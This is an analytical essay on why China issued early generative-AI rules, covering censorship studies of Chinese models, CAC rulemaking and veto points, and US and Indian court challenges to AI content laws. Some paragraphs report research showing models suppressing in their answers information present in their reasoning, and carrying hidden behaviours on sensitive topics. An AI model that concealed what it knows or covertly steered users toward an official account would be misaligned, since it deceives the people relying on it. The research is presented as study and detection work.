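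Refusals are the easiest distortion to count, but they may be becoming less important. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Chinese and two Western models that can read images. Half of the 21,708 trials were in Chinese and half in English, and most used photographs on subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 1989 protests. Chinese models gave answers that advanced the official Chinese account, such as calling a detention centre a vocational school, in 12.9 percent of trials, compared with 4.0 percent for the Western models. On sensitive images the figures were 18.4 and 5.9 percent, and on harmless ones 3.5 and 0.4 percent. The size of the gap depended on which AI system graded the answers, and with only nine models the gap was not statistically significant at the model level.

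Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, official framing rose from 4.8 to 33.0 percent while refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 percent. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found a similar shift in text. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused a quarter of sensitive questions in Chinese. Two models from February 2026 refused none, but their answers received the maximum score for party framing. China's testing standard would favor this shift, because it limits how many permitted political questions a model may refuse and still requires checks on its answers.

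*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tests ten models against the Chinese rules. It reports the widest gaps between Chinese and foreign models on the constitution and core socialist values. Their refusal rates were similar only on discrimination, where foreign developers have their own reasons to be careful.

Chinese companies do not all behave alike, though. Frank screened 46 models with 32 sensitive questions about China, each paired with a parallel question about the West, such as Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings. Of the 38 models with usable results, only four refused the questions about China far more often than the Western ones. The gap was 74 points for both Baidu's Ernie and Qwen3-8B, 38 for Amazon's Nova, an American model, and 21 for Meituan's model. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 had a gap of 9 points and MiniMax had none. In a separate test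 in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94 percent of its answers, while Zhipu's GLM-4-9B gave none and was accurate in 88 percent.

This is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that the rules dictate how a model behaves, because the Interim Measures bind services for the mainland public, and Frank reached the 46 models through OpenRouter, an international reseller. A company can satisfy the CAC with a filter on its Chinese website while leaving the model itself fairly open. Other companies build the restriction into the model. *R1dacted* (2025) documents censorship in DeepSeek's R1 when users run it on their own computers, and includes a collection of more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censored.

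### Regulation or censored training data

A model trained on a censored internet might repeat the official account even if its developer received no instructions. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that this happens in *State media control influences large language models*. They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public set of training text, with articles that China's propaganda authorities had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

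The researchers then trained Llama 2, an American model, further on the scripted articles. After 6,400 examples, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. GPT-3.5, which no Chinese regulator oversees, was also more favourable to China when they asked it in Chinese than in English. So some pro-government slant in a Chinese model does not prove that the Interim Measures caused it.

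Several findings suggest that censored data only partly explains the behavior of Chinese models. The effect of such data should be strongest in Chinese, but in Pan and Xu's results the gap between Chinese and English was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, naming China raised refusals by 62 points in English and by only about 20 in Chinese, partly because the models dodged more questions in Chinese without openly refusing.

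The models also seem to have the information they withhold. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares R1's visible reasoning with its answers on 99 heavily censored topics. For nearly all of them, sensitive keywords appear in the reasoning but not in the answer. Liu and colleagues asked Chinese models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. Three models never refused this task, and they correctly labelled 95 percent of the purely critical requests as posing no risk of mobilisation.

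*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closest to locating the cause of Qwen's unusual behaviour on sensitive Chinese topics. Researchers trained a base Qwen model, which had not yet been through the later stage of training where developers shape behaviour, to imitate the finished model's internal activity on harmless prompts. The trained model also matched the finished one on other subjects, but not on sensitive Chinese topics. The same procedure on a pair of Llama models showed no such failure. Qwen's behaviour on these topics therefore probably comes from the later stage of training, though the experiment can't prove that anyone intended it.

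Pan and Xu offer two further checks, and both are weaker. First, Chinese and American models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions. This rules out a general lack of skill as the explanation, but censored training data would produce the same pattern, since censors remove sensitive material first. Second, ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one of the four that dated from before the Interim Measures took effect. But it came from a university, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which cover chatbots, had been in force since January 2023.

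This evidence makes it likely that Chinese developers deliberately restrict political answers, but it doesn't show that the AI rules made them do so. Chinese internet companies have had to police political speech for many years and might have built the same restrictions under the older law. American models also showed a similar but smaller reaction to China in the tests by Liu and colleagues, which is another reason for caution because no Chinese rule explains it.

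### The other motives, and the question of timing

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) attributes three main goals and one auxiliary goal to the people who wrote the rules. The University of Melbourne paper lists five motives and differs from Sheehan mainly on how much regulators care about AI's effects on ordinary people.

| Motive | Sheehan | University of Melbourne | Example |
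|---|---|---|---|
| Control of information, political stability | Overriding goal | Main motive | Filing for services that can sway opinion |
| AI's social, ethical and economic effects | Main goal | Auxiliary motive | Fair pay and rest for workers whose schedules algorithms set |
| Economic growth | Part of the goal of leading in AI | Main motive | Encouragement for chips and computing power |
| Leadership in AI technology | Main goal | Main motive | Research exemption |
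| Leadership in AI rules | Auxiliary goal, "nice-to-have" | Auxiliary motive | None that is clear |

Censorship alone does not explain some of the provisions in these rules. The 2021 order lets users switch off recommendations and bars unreasonable price discrimination, and the Interim Measures require providers to keep minors from becoming dependent on chatbots.

Defenders of the information-control view can reply that such provisions explain the content of the rules but not their timing. This reply is convincing for recommendation algorithms. The party's quarrel with Toutiao dates from 2016 to 2018, before the 2020 magazine article that turned public opinion against the treatment of food delivery workers, and the clause on workers' schedules was added to a rule already being prepared. Industrial policy is also a reason to wait. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn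 from the EU's AI Act before writing their own rules, but went ahead without it because the act was moving slowly. Some concern was urgent enough to outweigh the benefit of waiting.

The reply is much less convincing for deepfakes. By Sheehan's own account, deepfakes were first seen in China as a threat to privacy and to people's rights over their own image. In February 2019 a clip from an old television drama went viral after an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's. In April a subcommittee of the legislature announced amendments to the civil code against faking a person's likeness. The November notice on online audio and video was probably a hurried response to public anger about Zao, a face-swapping app launched in August. Virginia had extended its law on nude images to fabricated ones in March, so two very different governments reacted to similar abuses within weeks of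 each other. Information control better explains why China's rules later expanded to cover every kind of synthetic media and require "the correct political direction".

The wish to control information also does not fully explain the timing of the rules, because that wish hardly changed. The party was attacking Toutiao's algorithms in 2017 but didn't publish a draft order on such algorithms until August 2021. According to Sheehan, the CAC left much to companies' self-regulation until 2019 and took a harder line from 2020 to 2022, during a wider crackdown on technology firms. The order may have come when it did because the leadership had become willing to confront those firms.

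China's Interim Measures are the best example in support of this view. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft of the measures on 11 April, less than five months after ChatGPT's release and before the first big wave of Chinese chatbots that summer and autumn. The CAC acted with very little evidence of harm, as a censor would under this view.

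### Censors without AI rules

Many governments want to control political speech, and most of them wrote no early rules for generative AI. For example, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports very high refusal rates for two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, when users ask in Russian about political figures, though Russia had no counterpart to the Interim Measures at the time. Some of those refusals may reflect ignorance or ordinary caution, but they suggest that a state can restrict what chatbots say through general pressure on its companies.

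Censors may also get some of what they want without doing anything. Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of a particular language. Commercial models portrayed the government more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is a correlation, but it fits their experiment with Llama 2.

The desire to control information doesn't by itself lead to a filing system, a question bank and a list of 31 risks. A domestic AI industry may also be needed. A government whose citizens use mostly foreign chatbots can block them, as China did with ChatGPT. Detailed duties for providers are worthwhile only where there are many domestic providers to regulate, and in 2023 few countries outside the United States could build large models of their own. If so, China regulated early because it was both a censor and a major producer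 of AI, and other authoritarian states would have had little reason to follow until they had an industry too.

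## The view that early rules reflect administrative capacity and few veto points

The second explanation for China's timing concerns the state's ability to regulate more than its motives. By 2023 the CAC could issue binding rules without asking a legislature, it ran a register of algorithms, and the companies it supervised already employed large numbers of content reviewers. In April 2018, after the CAC blocked downloads of Toutiao, the app's founder promised to expand its review staff from 6,000 to 10,000. Soon after the CAC published its draft on generative AI in 2023, an article in The Diplomat argued that Beijing could move fast because it could impose broad restrictions unchallenged.

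### Veto points and the rank of a rule

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. A veto point is a stage at which such a player can block a change. Policy changes only if every veto player prefers the new version, so adding a player can narrow the range of possible changes but never widen it. The range also narrows as the players' preferences move further apart.

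Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10, existing law stands at 2, and each player accepts any rule closer to what it wants than existing law is. An agency that wants 8 would accept anything stricter than 2. If an industry ministry that wants 4 must also agree, the new rule has to stay below 6. If a third player that wants 1 must agree as well, the law stays at 2, because that player would accept only a looser rule.

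The number of actors who can block a law depends on its type. A Chinese statute needs a vote of the National People's Congress or, much more often, its Standing Committee, which normally reads a bill three times but may read it only twice when members broadly agree. A departmental rule needs approval only from the agency that issues it and any other agencies that sign it, and Chinese courts cannot annul it. The EU AI Act needed a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and the support of governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

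The easier route, a departmental rule, has limits. Under China's Legislation Law, such a rule must implement a higher law and cannot impose new duties without one. The penalties it sets can only be warnings, public criticism and fines, which the State Council, China's cabinet, generally caps at 100,000 yuan. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures set its maximum fine at that amount.

### How the CAC makes a rule

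Sheehan, who interviewed some of the advisers involved, describes the CAC's rulemaking as a process with many participants and several rounds of revision. Enow, a student at Oxford, writes in *The 30-Day problem* that China's government can choose an AI model on a Monday and have it running nationwide by Friday. That may or may not be true of surveillance software, but the CAC does not make rules that way.

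Preparation for the rules began well before any draft. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. A think tank under the industry ministry led the committee, with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee held workshops with platform companies, wrote a pledge for the companies to sign, drafted technical requirements for news recommendation and collected examples of deepfake software. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a five-year outline for legislation. Sheehan counts this as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years making itself the obvious regulator for both.

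One of the CAC's bureaus then writes the text. It may consult more than a hundred experts on a single rule, and it sometimes asks a few of them to draft passages. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries and finally to the public for comment. A revised version goes back to the ministries before publication. The CAC usually issues the first draft alone and the final text with other agencies.

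The CAC may have to make concessions to other agencies that co-sign its rules. The market regulator joined the order on recommendation algorithms between the draft and the final version, and a clause against monopolistic use of algorithms was added in the same period. Companies also have influence. Tencent's research institute argued in May 2020 that "deepfake" was an unfair name for all AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC adopted both the term and the institute's broad definition, which included text and image enhancement. Tencent may have helped produce a milder rule that covered far more of its own business.

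The Interim Measures moved through these stages quickly. Public comment closed on 10 May 2023, and according to the preamble of the final order, a CAC meeting approved the measures on 23 May. The seven agencies issued them on 10 July, so about half of the 90 days between draft and signature came after the CAC had approved a text. Officials have not published an account of those seven weeks. The six other signatories included the ministries of science and industry and the state planning agency, which all have reasons to want a strong AI industry, and the final text was much more lenient towards developers than the draft. On the scale above, the CAC may have wanted 8 and accepted something below 6.

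China therefore has veto points, but they are mostly inside the executive. The CAC can choose which ministries to bring in, the party leadership can overrule any of them, and no outsider can stop a rule that the CAC and the leadership both want.

### What the CAC reused

The Interim Measures introduce few new procedures. The filing procedure, the test for who must file, and the self-assessment report that accompanies a filing all come from the 2022 order on recommendation algorithms.

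The Chinese state has long kept registers of this kind. They cover construction projects, published books and the colours of cars. The state extended them to websites in the early years of the internet, and the CAC started one for blockchain services in 2019. Liu Deliang, a Chinese law professor, called for a register of algorithms in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. According to Sheehan, an expert whom the CAC consulted also pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

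At first the register collected fairly basic facts. Companies had ten working days after launch to submit the algorithm's name, type and use, along with the self-assessment. Regulators wanted more for generative AI, so they kept the same procedure but withheld acceptance of a filing until the model satisfied them. In October 2023 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a draft of the tests that models would have to pass.

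The testing standard's categories of illegal and unhealthy content also came from an existing general rule on online material, which the CAC issued in December 2019. A regulator without existing definitions would have had to agree on them first.

### Elapsed time

The CAC published its draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023, and the final version took effect 126 days later. The EU AI Act took 1,198 days from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force, nine and a half times as long.

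| Measure | Type | Count starts | Count ends | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, order on recommendation algorithms | Departmental rule | Draft, 27 August 2021 | In force, 1 March 2022 | 186 |
| China, Deep Synthesis Provisions | Departmental rule | Draft, 28 January 2022 | In force, 10 January 2023 | 347 |
| China, Interim Measures | Departmental rule | Draft, 11 April 2023 | In force, 15 August 2023 | 126 |
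| EU AI Act | Statute | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | In force, 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |
| United States, FCC ruling on AI voices | Agency ruling | Inquiry, mid-November 2023 | In force, 8 February 2024 | About 85 |
| China, law against cross-border corruption | Statute | First reading, 25 August 2026 | Adopted, 6 November 2026 | 73 |

The nine-and-a-half-fold gap depends heavily on where the count starts. The website of the *People's Daily* attacked recommendation algorithms in September 2017, four and a half years before China's order on them took effect. The EU published a white paper on AI in February 2020, also four and a half years before its act entered into force. Both starting points are debatable, since the EU had appointed an expert group in 2018. But measured from the first serious official attention, China's first algorithm rules were no faster than the EU's general statute. China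 was really quick only with its third measure, which could build on the first two.

A better comparison is between two agencies. In the United States the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone calls, and in mid-November 2023 it opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls (automated mass calls). On 21 January 2024 New Hampshire voters received robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later the FCC ruled unanimously, with immediate effect, that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use them therefore need the recipient's prior consent, and state attorneys general can sue those who don't get it. The process, from the opening of the inquiry to the ruling taking effect, took about two-thirds as long as the Interim Measures.

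The FCC acted quickly because Congress had supplied the ban and the penalties in 1991, so the agency only had to interpret one word. It could not have required chatbots to pass a content test. To propose a new duty for callers to disclose their use of AI voices, it had to open a separate rulemaking in August 2024. Courts can also undo part of its work. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case under the same act, that federal trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of it.

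Both agencies acted within months on questions that existing law already let them decide, but the CAC can decide far more. It has authority over online content in general, which no American agency has, so most American rules on AI output have to go through Congress or a state legislature. Administrative capacity here means a broad delegation of power more than skilled or numerous officials.

### The AI law that China has not passed

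China still has no general AI law, which suggests that its institutions do not make it quick at every kind of regulation. The State Council announced work on one in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a collection of expert comments from Stanford University. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a law firm's note, took the 2024 plan to mean that a draft would reach the Standing Committee that year, but none did.

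The project then faded. In March 2025 Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee, promised more research on AI. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) interpreted this as caution at a time when industry wanted growth and China was competing with the United States. Some members of the full congress kept pressing for a law, and their proposals made the front page of *Legal Daily* that June, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. But Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* left out recurring proposals, including the AI law, on which the previous year's committee reports had offered nothing meaningful.

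In March 2026 Zhao again promised to step up research, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). The preface to the State Council's plan for the year, translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), mentions faster "comprehensive legislation" on AI. The plan lists 14 bills for submission and 28 in preparation, including laws on pharmacists and blood donation, but none is an AI law.

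Officials have since sounded more eager. In July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised to speed up the AI law, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November another NDRC official promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, according to the business news outlet Caixin, which added that China still had no national law devoted to AI. On 6 November the Standing Committee ended a session without passing an AI law. It did pass laws on corruption, water and Antarctica, and it ratified the agreement establishing WAICO, the AI organisation that 29 states founded in Shanghai in July, according to that day's *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua.

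The State Council put the law on its agenda in June 2023. By September 2026 the government had still not published a draft, and the project had already taken longer than the EU AI Act took from proposal to entry into force. Scholars wrote the texts in circulation, including a model law of April 2024 that would require licences only for activities on a restricted list.

The legislature itself is not slow. The law against cross-border corruption had its first reading on 25 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of that day, and passed 73 days later, though officials had already been drafting it. The law firm ADVANT Nctm (2026) found that only four of the 16 bills due for submission under the 2025 plan were still pending. Bills on the list usually advance, so the AI law is being held up earlier, among ministries or at the top of the party.

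A general law would have to settle questions that the CAC's rules can leave open. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in Liaowang, a weekly magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, lists liability for harm caused by AI, citizens' rights and governance across regions among the questions that need national legislation. Its interviewees also wanted clear rules on intellectual property in training data. Each answer would take something from a ministry, an industry or the courts, and a statute is harder to correct than a departmental rule. The Interim Measures, by contrast, covered one kind of service, had one lead agency and could rely on penalties in older laws. This fits Tsebelis's theory quite well, because more players have to agree to a general law and their preferences are further apart.

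The leadership may instead have preferred to wait. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which excerpts an interview with two legal scholars, presents passing targeted rules before a general law as a deliberate method that produces more precise rules. Urgent matters can meanwhile go into existing statutes. In October 2025 legislators considered an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that supported AI research and stronger monitoring of AI's risks, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), and the 2026 bill on road traffic has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. The legal guide publisher Chambers describes a shift away from a standalone law and towards the existing framework.

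Without seeing the ministries' correspondence, it is hard to tell whether a law was blocked or unwanted. Either way, the case limits the argument from capacity. Chinese institutions can produce narrow rules quickly when the leadership wants them, but their speed is little evidence of whether the leadership will want broad ones.

Local legislatures have begun to fill the gap. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed laws to promote the AI industry in 2022, and Liaowang reports a second wave of local legislation in 2026. Drafts for Jiangsu province and for Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen have had their first reading, and Guangzhou's is about to have its third. Jiangsu's draft would require providers to explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as health care, finance and justice. Hangzhou's draft, which had not yet had a first reading, would guard against companies using AI as a pretext for abusive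 layoffs.

### Leniency and severity

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubts that China is a strict regulator of AI. Her book *High Wire* (2024) describes a cycle in how China treats its technology companies. While the leadership wants growth, agencies leave companies alone and problems accumulate. Bad news travels slowly up the hierarchy, so leaders notice late, often after a scandal. Once they signal displeasure, agencies compete to show loyalty, and the courts do little to restrain them. The crackdown then goes too far and frightens investors, and the leadership orders a retreat, which starts the cycle again.

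Administrative capacity can't explain why the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) used its powers heavily in 2021 and more gently in 2023, because the agency dates from 2014 and had much the same legal powers throughout. The Carnegie Endowment calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era", with large investments and minimal regulation. The CAC drafted its orders on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis during the crackdown that followed. The Interim Measures on generative AI then softened between the April 2023 draft and the final version in July, when the economy was weak and Beijing wanted its companies to catch up with OpenAI.

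Zhang has also argued that the Interim Measures do little to protect the public and serve largely to signal the state's support for the industry. In a 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate, Zhang wrote that China often puts promoting AI ahead of its privacy and intellectual property laws, which leads to lax enforcement. Western companies face copyright lawsuits and strict compliance rules. The Chinese state, by contrast, has good reasons to go easy on the companies it regulates, because it is also a supplier, customer and investor in the industry.

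This seems right for personal data and copyright, but much less so for political speech. Regulators refused to accept filings until chatbots gave satisfactory answers, which is severe by any democracy's standards. The commentary's evidence also comes largely from facial recognition and data access, in the United Arab Emirates as well as China, and has little bearing on chatbots. Counting rules or comparing their dates would not show this difference, because the same Interim Measures cover both training data and political content, and regulators seem to care far more about political content.

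### The cost of speed

The CAC's first attempts were vague. Its 2019 notice on audio and video did not make clear which services it covered or how to label AI-generated content, and Sheehan suggests that the vague scope may have been intentional. When the algorithm register opened in 2022, many companies did not know whether they had to use it. The first batch of registered algorithms included search-engine filters and apps that recommend parenting tips. Officials were also still learning, and according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheehan cites, staff from ByteDance, Toutiao's owner, had to explain their algorithms to the CAC with metaphors and simplified language.

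Chinese regulators' frequent revisions are partly deliberate. Sheehan describes them issuing a rule, watching what happens, and then clarifying or extending the parts that work. This suits a technology that changes every few months. The CAC had not foreseen ChatGPT when it drafted the Deep Synthesis Provisions, so it quickly wrote new rules. Despite their longer procedure, EU legislators also had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through. The Chinese method burdens companies, which must satisfy requirements that regulators are still working out. In the summer of 2023, firms waiting for the CAC to accept their filings had no published test to refer to.

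The rules also carry less legal weight than a statute would. The two scholars in the *China Daily* interview want to move registration and security assessment into higher-level law when the time is right, to make them more authoritative and easier to enforce.

A legislature or a strong court might also have asked who regulates the government. Enow credits the EU's long deliberations with a law that addresses bias, transparency and accountability in ways that China's rapid deployment of AI does not. This overstates the difference between the texts, since the Chinese rules ban discrimination and require labels, but the gap in accountability is real. New York City's directory lists algorithms that public agencies use, so that citizens can check on their government, whereas China's register lists those of private companies and gives the state far more detail than it gives the public. Sheehan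 concludes that Chinese citizens have meaningful protection against companies but no comparable protection against the party-state. The EU act, by comparison, restricts police use of facial recognition in public places.

Hangzhou's local legislature is making the first Chinese moves to close that gap. Its draft would require public bodies that use algorithms to help make decisions to disclose the basic logic and main parameters, and to keep records that let others trace how they reached the result.

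## The view that free-speech protections slow democracies down

The third explanation for China's timing is that courts in many democracies strike down rules like China's early ones, which mostly govern what content an AI system may produce. Nobody in China can ask a judge to annul the list of 31 risks, but an American company could challenge such a list and would probably sue the day it appeared.

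If Congress had copied the Interim Measures in 2023 and applied them to an American equivalent of Lantern, the ban on harming the national image would have outlawed ordinary criticism of the government. The test questions would have let officials choose which political subjects the chatbot must avoid. Filing works much like approval in practice, so it would have amounted to a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American judges distrust more than almost any other restriction. Congressional lawyers know this, so such a bill would probably never be introduced. On this view, democracies had to deal with one harm at a time because they couldn't write a rule like China's.

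If free-speech protections explain why democracies regulate generative AI later, we would expect their courts to strike down broad rules on AI content and uphold narrow ones. We would also expect democracies to adopt rules that have little to do with speech no later than authoritarian states do.

### How American courts review a speech rule

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court has long applied it to the states as well. Judges usually work through a set of questions when they review a law under it.

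1. Does the rule depend on content? A ban on loudspeakers after midnight does not. A ban on loudspeakers that discuss elections does, and a ban on those that criticise the mayor also discriminates by viewpoint, which is worse.
2. Does the speech fall under an old exception, such as defamation, fraud or incitement to imminent violence? Falsehood alone is not an exception. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals.
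3. If the rule depends on content and no exception applies, does it survive strict scrutiny? The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more speech than necessary and no milder measure would work.
4. Does the rule force people to say something? Judges treat compelled disclosure as a restriction too. They are lenient about plain facts in commerce, such as a warning on a product, and strict about statements that a law forces into political or artistic work.

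Few laws survive strict scrutiny in US courts. The Cyberspace Administration of China's April 2023 draft would have struggled to meet the test's second requirement, narrow tailoring, because it required output to be true and so would have penalised output simply for being false.

### California's two election laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "deep state puppet". The title included the word "parody". Elon Musk reposted the video the same day without saying it was a parody, and it drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. The video may have hurried the bills, but it didn't cause them. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California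 law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) pointed out that legislators had introduced one of them, AB 2839, in February.

| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who distributes the material | Platforms with at least a million users in California |
| Material | Realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in an election | Much the same, once someone reports it |
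| Duty | Don't distribute it; label parody | Answer reports within 36 hours; remove or label fakes within 72 |
| Who can sue | Officials and anyone who received the material | Candidates, officials and government lawyers |
| Ground of the ruling | First Amendment | Section 230, a federal statute |

Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed AB 2839. On 2 October 2024, after the law had been in force for 15 days, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked it in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and others joined the case, and Mendez made the block permanent on 29 August 2025.

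In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the reasoning of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California closely follows the steps above. AB 2839 depended on content because it applied only to certain topics, such as candidates and voting machines. It also discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes that made a candidate look bad but not equally deceptive ones that made the candidate look good. Broadcasters and candidates had easier rules than everyone else.

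California argued that AB 2839 resembled older laws on defamation and fraud, but Mendez disagreed. Fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie, whereas AB 2839 covered anything "reasonably likely" to do harm. It also let any recipient sue, even over a repost, while defamation law lets the injured person sue.

Mendez then accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in stopping them, which satisfied half of the strict scrutiny test. The state's evidence included the robocalls in Joe Biden's cloned voice. California failed the other half because it had to prove that milder options would not work, and Mendez found that it hadn't seriously explored them. The options he listed included a law limited to provable lies about when and where to vote, allowing only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue, and public education. One side's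 expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections to catch them, while the opposing expert pointed to Community Notes, the system through which users of X add context to posts.

The exemption for parody didn't save the law, because it covered only labeled parody. (California's 2019 election law had exempted satire outright.) The label's text had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen, and Mendez wrote that it "would kill the joke." He also held that the law was too vague.

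This is one trial judge's ruling, and a higher court may never review it because the appeal concerns only AB 2655. The ruling also leaves legislators a good deal of room to regulate. For example, a ban on fake recordings that give voters the wrong polling date would probably pass the same test.

### The separate role of Section 230

On 5 August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2655 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so a state can't make a platform liable for failing to remove a user's video. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported the ruling as a victory for X Corp., one of the plaintiffs.

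California appealed on 19 September 2025, arguing that AB 2655 didn't treat platforms as publishers because publishers choose what to carry and the law left platforms no choice. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) replies that this is backwards, since Congress passed Section 230 partly so that platforms would make those choices themselves. According to the brief, Mendez had counted at least 866 candidates in the 2026 election cycle whom the law would cover, and perhaps several hundred thousand elected officials across the country.

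The other plaintiffs want the appeals court to also rule on whether the law is constitutional. Their lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom (2026) argue that it would make platforms censor speech for the state. The parties filed their answering briefs in March 2026. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running account by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, listed no decision as of August.

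Section 230 complicates the free-speech explanation because it is an ordinary statute. Congress could amend it with a majority in the House, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Part of what looks like a constitutional barrier to American rules on AI content is therefore a policy that Congress chose in 1996 and has mostly kept.

### Were the legislatures slow?

California's legislature took about seven months to pass AB 2839, roughly as long as the CAC's order on recommendation algorithms took to go from draft to taking effect. Minnesota acted earlier, making election deepfakes a crime in May 2023, the same month a CAC meeting approved the Interim Measures. More than twenty American states have passed such laws. California legislators also passed AB 2655, even though, according to X Corp.'s brief, its legislative history described Section 230 as a serious problem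 for the bill.

So these legislatures acted quickly despite speech protections. The protections affected what happened afterwards, and the results vary. Minnesota's law punishes anyone who, within 90 days of an election, knowingly spreads a realistic fake without the consent of the person shown, in order to hurt a candidate or sway the result. Kohls challenged it together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's repost of the Harris video.

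Kohls and Franson, who are challenging Minnesota's election deepfake law, were denied a preliminary injunction for reasons that have little to do with free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces the ruling of 9 February 2026 by the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit. Kohls couldn't sue, because a video marked as parody isn't a deepfake under Minnesota's definition. Franson could, but had waited 16 months to sue after voting for the law as a legislator. The judges did not address whether the law is constitutional. In March the plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, according to documents in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

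In X Corp.'s separate suit, the judge dismissed the company's Section 230 claim but left its First Amendment claim open, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported. By September 2026 the state was asking her to dismiss an amended version, arguing that X faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. A statute can thus stay in force for more than three years without a ruling on its constitutionality.

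In September 2026, Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters had ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's election deepfake law.

### India and Mongolia

In April 2023, five days before the CAC published its draft on generative AI, India's IT ministry changed its rules for online platforms. It gave itself the power to set up a fact-checking unit that would identify false or misleading information about the central government's business. A platform that left such posts up risked losing its legal protection for what users posted. Like a Chinese departmental rule, the change needed no prior vote of the legislature.

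The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media groups challenged the rule. Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed in January 2024, and a third sided with the challengers that September. India's constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech, and falsehood isn't one of them. The two countries' governments acted at similar speed, but in India a court could overturn the result.

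India is an awkward example of a democracy, however, because V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy. In Uganda, another electoral autocracy, the constitutional court struck down criminal-libel provisions in March 2026. Independent courts may matter more here than free elections, and a country can have one without the other.

Mongolia's Constitutional Court struck down the country's criminal ban on false information in November 2025. Abbas and colleagues treat the Indian and Mongolian rulings as a sign that laws letting officials decide what is true are especially vulnerable in court, but they rightly warn that there are too few cases to establish a pattern. By their count, about a quarter of the world's binding laws on online information give officials this power, and most of these laws remain in force.

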